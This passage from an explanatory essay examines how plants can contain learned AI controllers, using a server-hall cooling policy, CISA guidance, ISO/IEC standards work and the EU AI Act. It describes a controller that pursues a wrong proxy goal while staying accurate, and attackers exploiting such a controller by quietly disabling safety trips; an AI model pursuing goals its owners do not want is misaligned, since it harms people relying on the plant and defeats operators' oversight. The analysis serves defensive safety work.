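The TRITON attackers would also have had to push the process past its limits to cause an accident. A learned controller with a wrong goal could do this for an attacker. If it drives the plant to its limits under certain conditions, the attacker only has to disable the trip quietly and wait for those conditions. Nothing published suggests that anyone has tried this.

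CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), co-written with four other US departments and agencies, recommends putting safety systems on a different part of the network from control systems. If operators discover an intruder on the safety network, the agencies suggest shutting the plant down, which limits the harm to financial loss. The surest defence is a device with no network connection. A spring-loaded relief valve opens at its set pressure regardless of any computer command, and a simple thermal switch could cut power to a hot rack.

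Shutting down can itself be unsafe. The smaller Polish heat and power plant, for example, heated homes in winter. In a server hall, stopping the cooling plant would make things worse, so the servers have to be off for the hall to be safe, but hospitals or emergency services may be using them. A sensitive trip also gives attackers a new way to cause disruption, since they can set it off with a false reading.

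### Harm that trips nothing

A trip protects against the harms its designers set limits for. A cooling policy can waste a tenth of a one-megawatt cooling plant's electricity, about 876 megawatt-hours a year, without bringing any sensor near an alarm. A trip would also miss compressor wear, or a product defect that only a laboratory test can find.

Stuxnet's makers apparently used this space, and an attacker who falsifies the server hall's return-air reading could keep the hottest rack just under 29°C indefinitely. Containment does little against harms like these unless engineers can express them as a limit on something measurable, such as compressor starts per day or energy use compared with what the PID loops would have needed.

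The monitor can also trip too often, because learned controllers are installed to save energy, which usually means running close to a limit. Suppose the hottest rack's temperature varies around its average with a standard deviation of half a degree, and the monitor compares one reading every five minutes with the 29°C threshold. At an average of 27°C, four standard deviations below the threshold, chance alone causes a trip about once in 110 days. At an average of 28°C, two standard deviations below, readings cross the threshold more than six times a day. Real readings are not independent, so the crossings would cluster, but the one-degree increase would still have a very large effect.

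Operators who face a nuisance switch every few hours will want to raise the threshold. Raising it to 30°C would restore the old rate of one switch every 110 days, but it would also break the condition for safe switching. A rack that warms by half a degree a minute for six minutes after reaching 30°C ends at 33°C, above the temperature at which damage begins. The problem would not be apparent until the first real emergency. A plant can guard against this by leaving the threshold alone, treating frequent switches as evidence against the learned controller, and reducing that controller's authority.

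### What a person can usefully approve

Another way to contain the harm is to have the controller propose actions and a person decide whether to approve them. Whether this works depends first on how often the controller acts. The cooling policy makes 288 decisions a day, so reviewing each for one minute would take an operator nearly five hours. Nobody could approve every command of a PID loop that acts every second. But changes to temperature limits, retrained policies and new daily production targets are infrequent enough for someone to examine properly. ENEOS's operators could review their controller's recommendations because they had previously adjusted the same valves by hand.

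The reviewer also needs information that doesn't come from the policy. A proposal to raise the supply air to 24.5°C looks equally reasonable whether the policy protects the racks or just follows the return air. An operator who sees only the proposal and the expected energy saving will approve it in both cases, so the approval mainly establishes who takes the blame. If the screen also showed the predicted temperature of the hottest rack, calculated independently of the policy, the operator would have some basis for refusing.

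People also get worse at the task with practice if the machine is nearly always right. In their December 2025 guidance on AI in operational technology, CISA and its partner agencies warn that operators may come to rely on AI and lose the skills they need to run the plant without it. The agencies recommend training staff to check the AI's output against other sources, including separate sensors and their own senses. In the server hall, staff could do this by walking past the racks.

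Industry appears cautious for now, at least in neighbouring areas. Timo Lindfors, who heads the network business at the IT company Advania, told the Finnish electronics publication ETN that he knew of no industrial site in Finland where AI changes the network without human approval. He wants any AI that proposes a change to supply a plan for undoing it, and notes that in many critical environments a second expert already checks changes that people make. He was talking about computer networks, and he sells services for them. Still, undo plans would also suit a plant, where operators could use them to identify the decisions that need close attention. An operator can reverse a temperature setting within minutes, but not the wear on a compressor or a spoiled batch.

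### The 2025 joint guidance

The December 2025 guidance comes from agencies in the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. They write that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, because it may be unreliable and can invent plausible but false information.

CISA and its partners are more flexible about learned controllers. They advise owners to limit, rather than forbid, active control by AI without a human in the loop, citing safety and delays, and warn that problems can escalate before operators notice them. Where AI does change control logic by itself, they suggest creating points at which people can step in, based on safety thresholds or readings from other sensors. They also advise owners to set thresholds for going back to non-AI systems, for example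 when the AI's performance drops too low, and to write procedures for bypassing or replacing the AI. The server hall's switch at 29°C is one such threshold. The agencies leave the numbers to each owner.

All of this is voluntary. NSA (2025), one of the co-authors, takes a slightly stronger tone in its press release, urging owners to adopt AI only where clear benefits outweigh the risks.

The guidance lists a dozen or so risks and notes that the list is incomplete. It includes model drift, described as a loss of accuracy when new data differ from the training data, and deliberate manipulation of data, models and software. It doesn't include a controller that stays accurate and skilful while pursuing something its owner doesn't want. The cooling policy would fit the entry on drift only loosely, because its predictions need not get worse. The recommended safeguards would still catch some wrong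 goals, since a threshold on rack temperature works whatever the cause. The guidance also recommends that suppliers tell customers if they find signs that their AI can take inappropriate action. This may be just as useful, since it would cover a supplier who discovers that its controller follows the wrong sensor.

The April 2026 zero-trust guide by CISA and its co-authors deals with intrusion. Under zero trust, a network trusts no user or device by default and assumes an attacker may already be inside. This approach does little about a wrong goal, because the cooling policy counts as an authorised device sending valid commands and would pass every identity check. The guide also describes detection based on a specification of valid behaviour. This technique wasn't intended for wrong goals, but it could help if engineers wrote the specification in terms of rack temperatures instead of network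 traffic.

### Standards

International standards bodies have so far produced guidance on AI and functional safety, the branch of engineering that covers trips and shutdowns. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) is a technical report, so it describes methods without setting requirements. It distinguishes AI inside a safety function from conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment, which is the arrangement in the server hall.

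A multi-part successor, TS 22440, is in preparation. *New Work Item Proposal*, from the British standards body BSI, lists the same two arrangements in the scope of the standard's guidance part, and says the document also includes general considerations on how security threats can affect an AI system's safety. The part with worked examples, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, was a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

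This work classifies cases by the AI's position relative to the safety function. The classification is useful for assessing containment, because a conventional safety trip protects against drift, intrusion or a wrong goal, provided the result crosses a limit. It is less useful for assessing waste and wear, which functional safety was not designed to cover.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is binding law, but most of its rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which took effect in July 2026, postponed them. The rules for the Act's listed uses, which include critical infrastructure, will now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028.

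McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a law firm's summary of the European Commission's draft guidelines, describes the criteria for the critical-infrastructure category as narrow. To qualify, an AI system must, among other conditions, be intended as a safety component in digital infrastructure, road traffic or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. According to the European Commission, the guidelines include examples of systems that should and should not count as high-risk.

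The July amendments changed the test for a safety component. AI qualifies if its failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety, whatever its maker calls it, but not if it is used only for non-safety aspects of matters such as performance optimisation, efficiency or automation. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), another law firm's summary, interprets the change as narrowing the definition while keeping the health and safety criterion.

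The cooling policy exists to save energy, so its supplier would probably argue that the Act's high-risk rules don't cover it. The counter-argument would be that overheated servers can endanger people who depend on them. The outcome is hard to predict, partly because a policy that competently holds the return air at 37°C, as it learned to in training, has arguably not malfunctioned. A good trip system also weakens the case for regulating the policy, since the policy's failure then endangers nobody. A conventional trip uses no AI, so the high-risk rules could apply to neither a plant's learned controller nor the trip that contains it, though other safety law may still apply to the trip.

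For systems that do qualify, the Act comes closer than the joint guidance to naming a wrong goal as a risk. The European Union says its requirements address bias, unpredictable model behaviour, poor robustness or accuracy, attacks by third parties and lack of transparency. Unpredictable behaviour is the closest match, but an imperfect one, because a policy with a proxy goal can be entirely predictable to anyone who knows the proxy. The list covers drift and intrusion more clearly.

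The amendments moved machinery out of the part of the Act where the full high-risk rules apply. The European Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the EU's machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028.

Older controllers may be exempt for much longer. If a supplier has lawfully sold one unit of a system before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless, but a frozen policy first sold in 2027 could go into private plants for years afterwards. The amendments don't specify whether retraining such a policy on new data, the obvious remedy for a wrong goal, would count as a significant change. If it did, suppliers would have a reason not to retrain.
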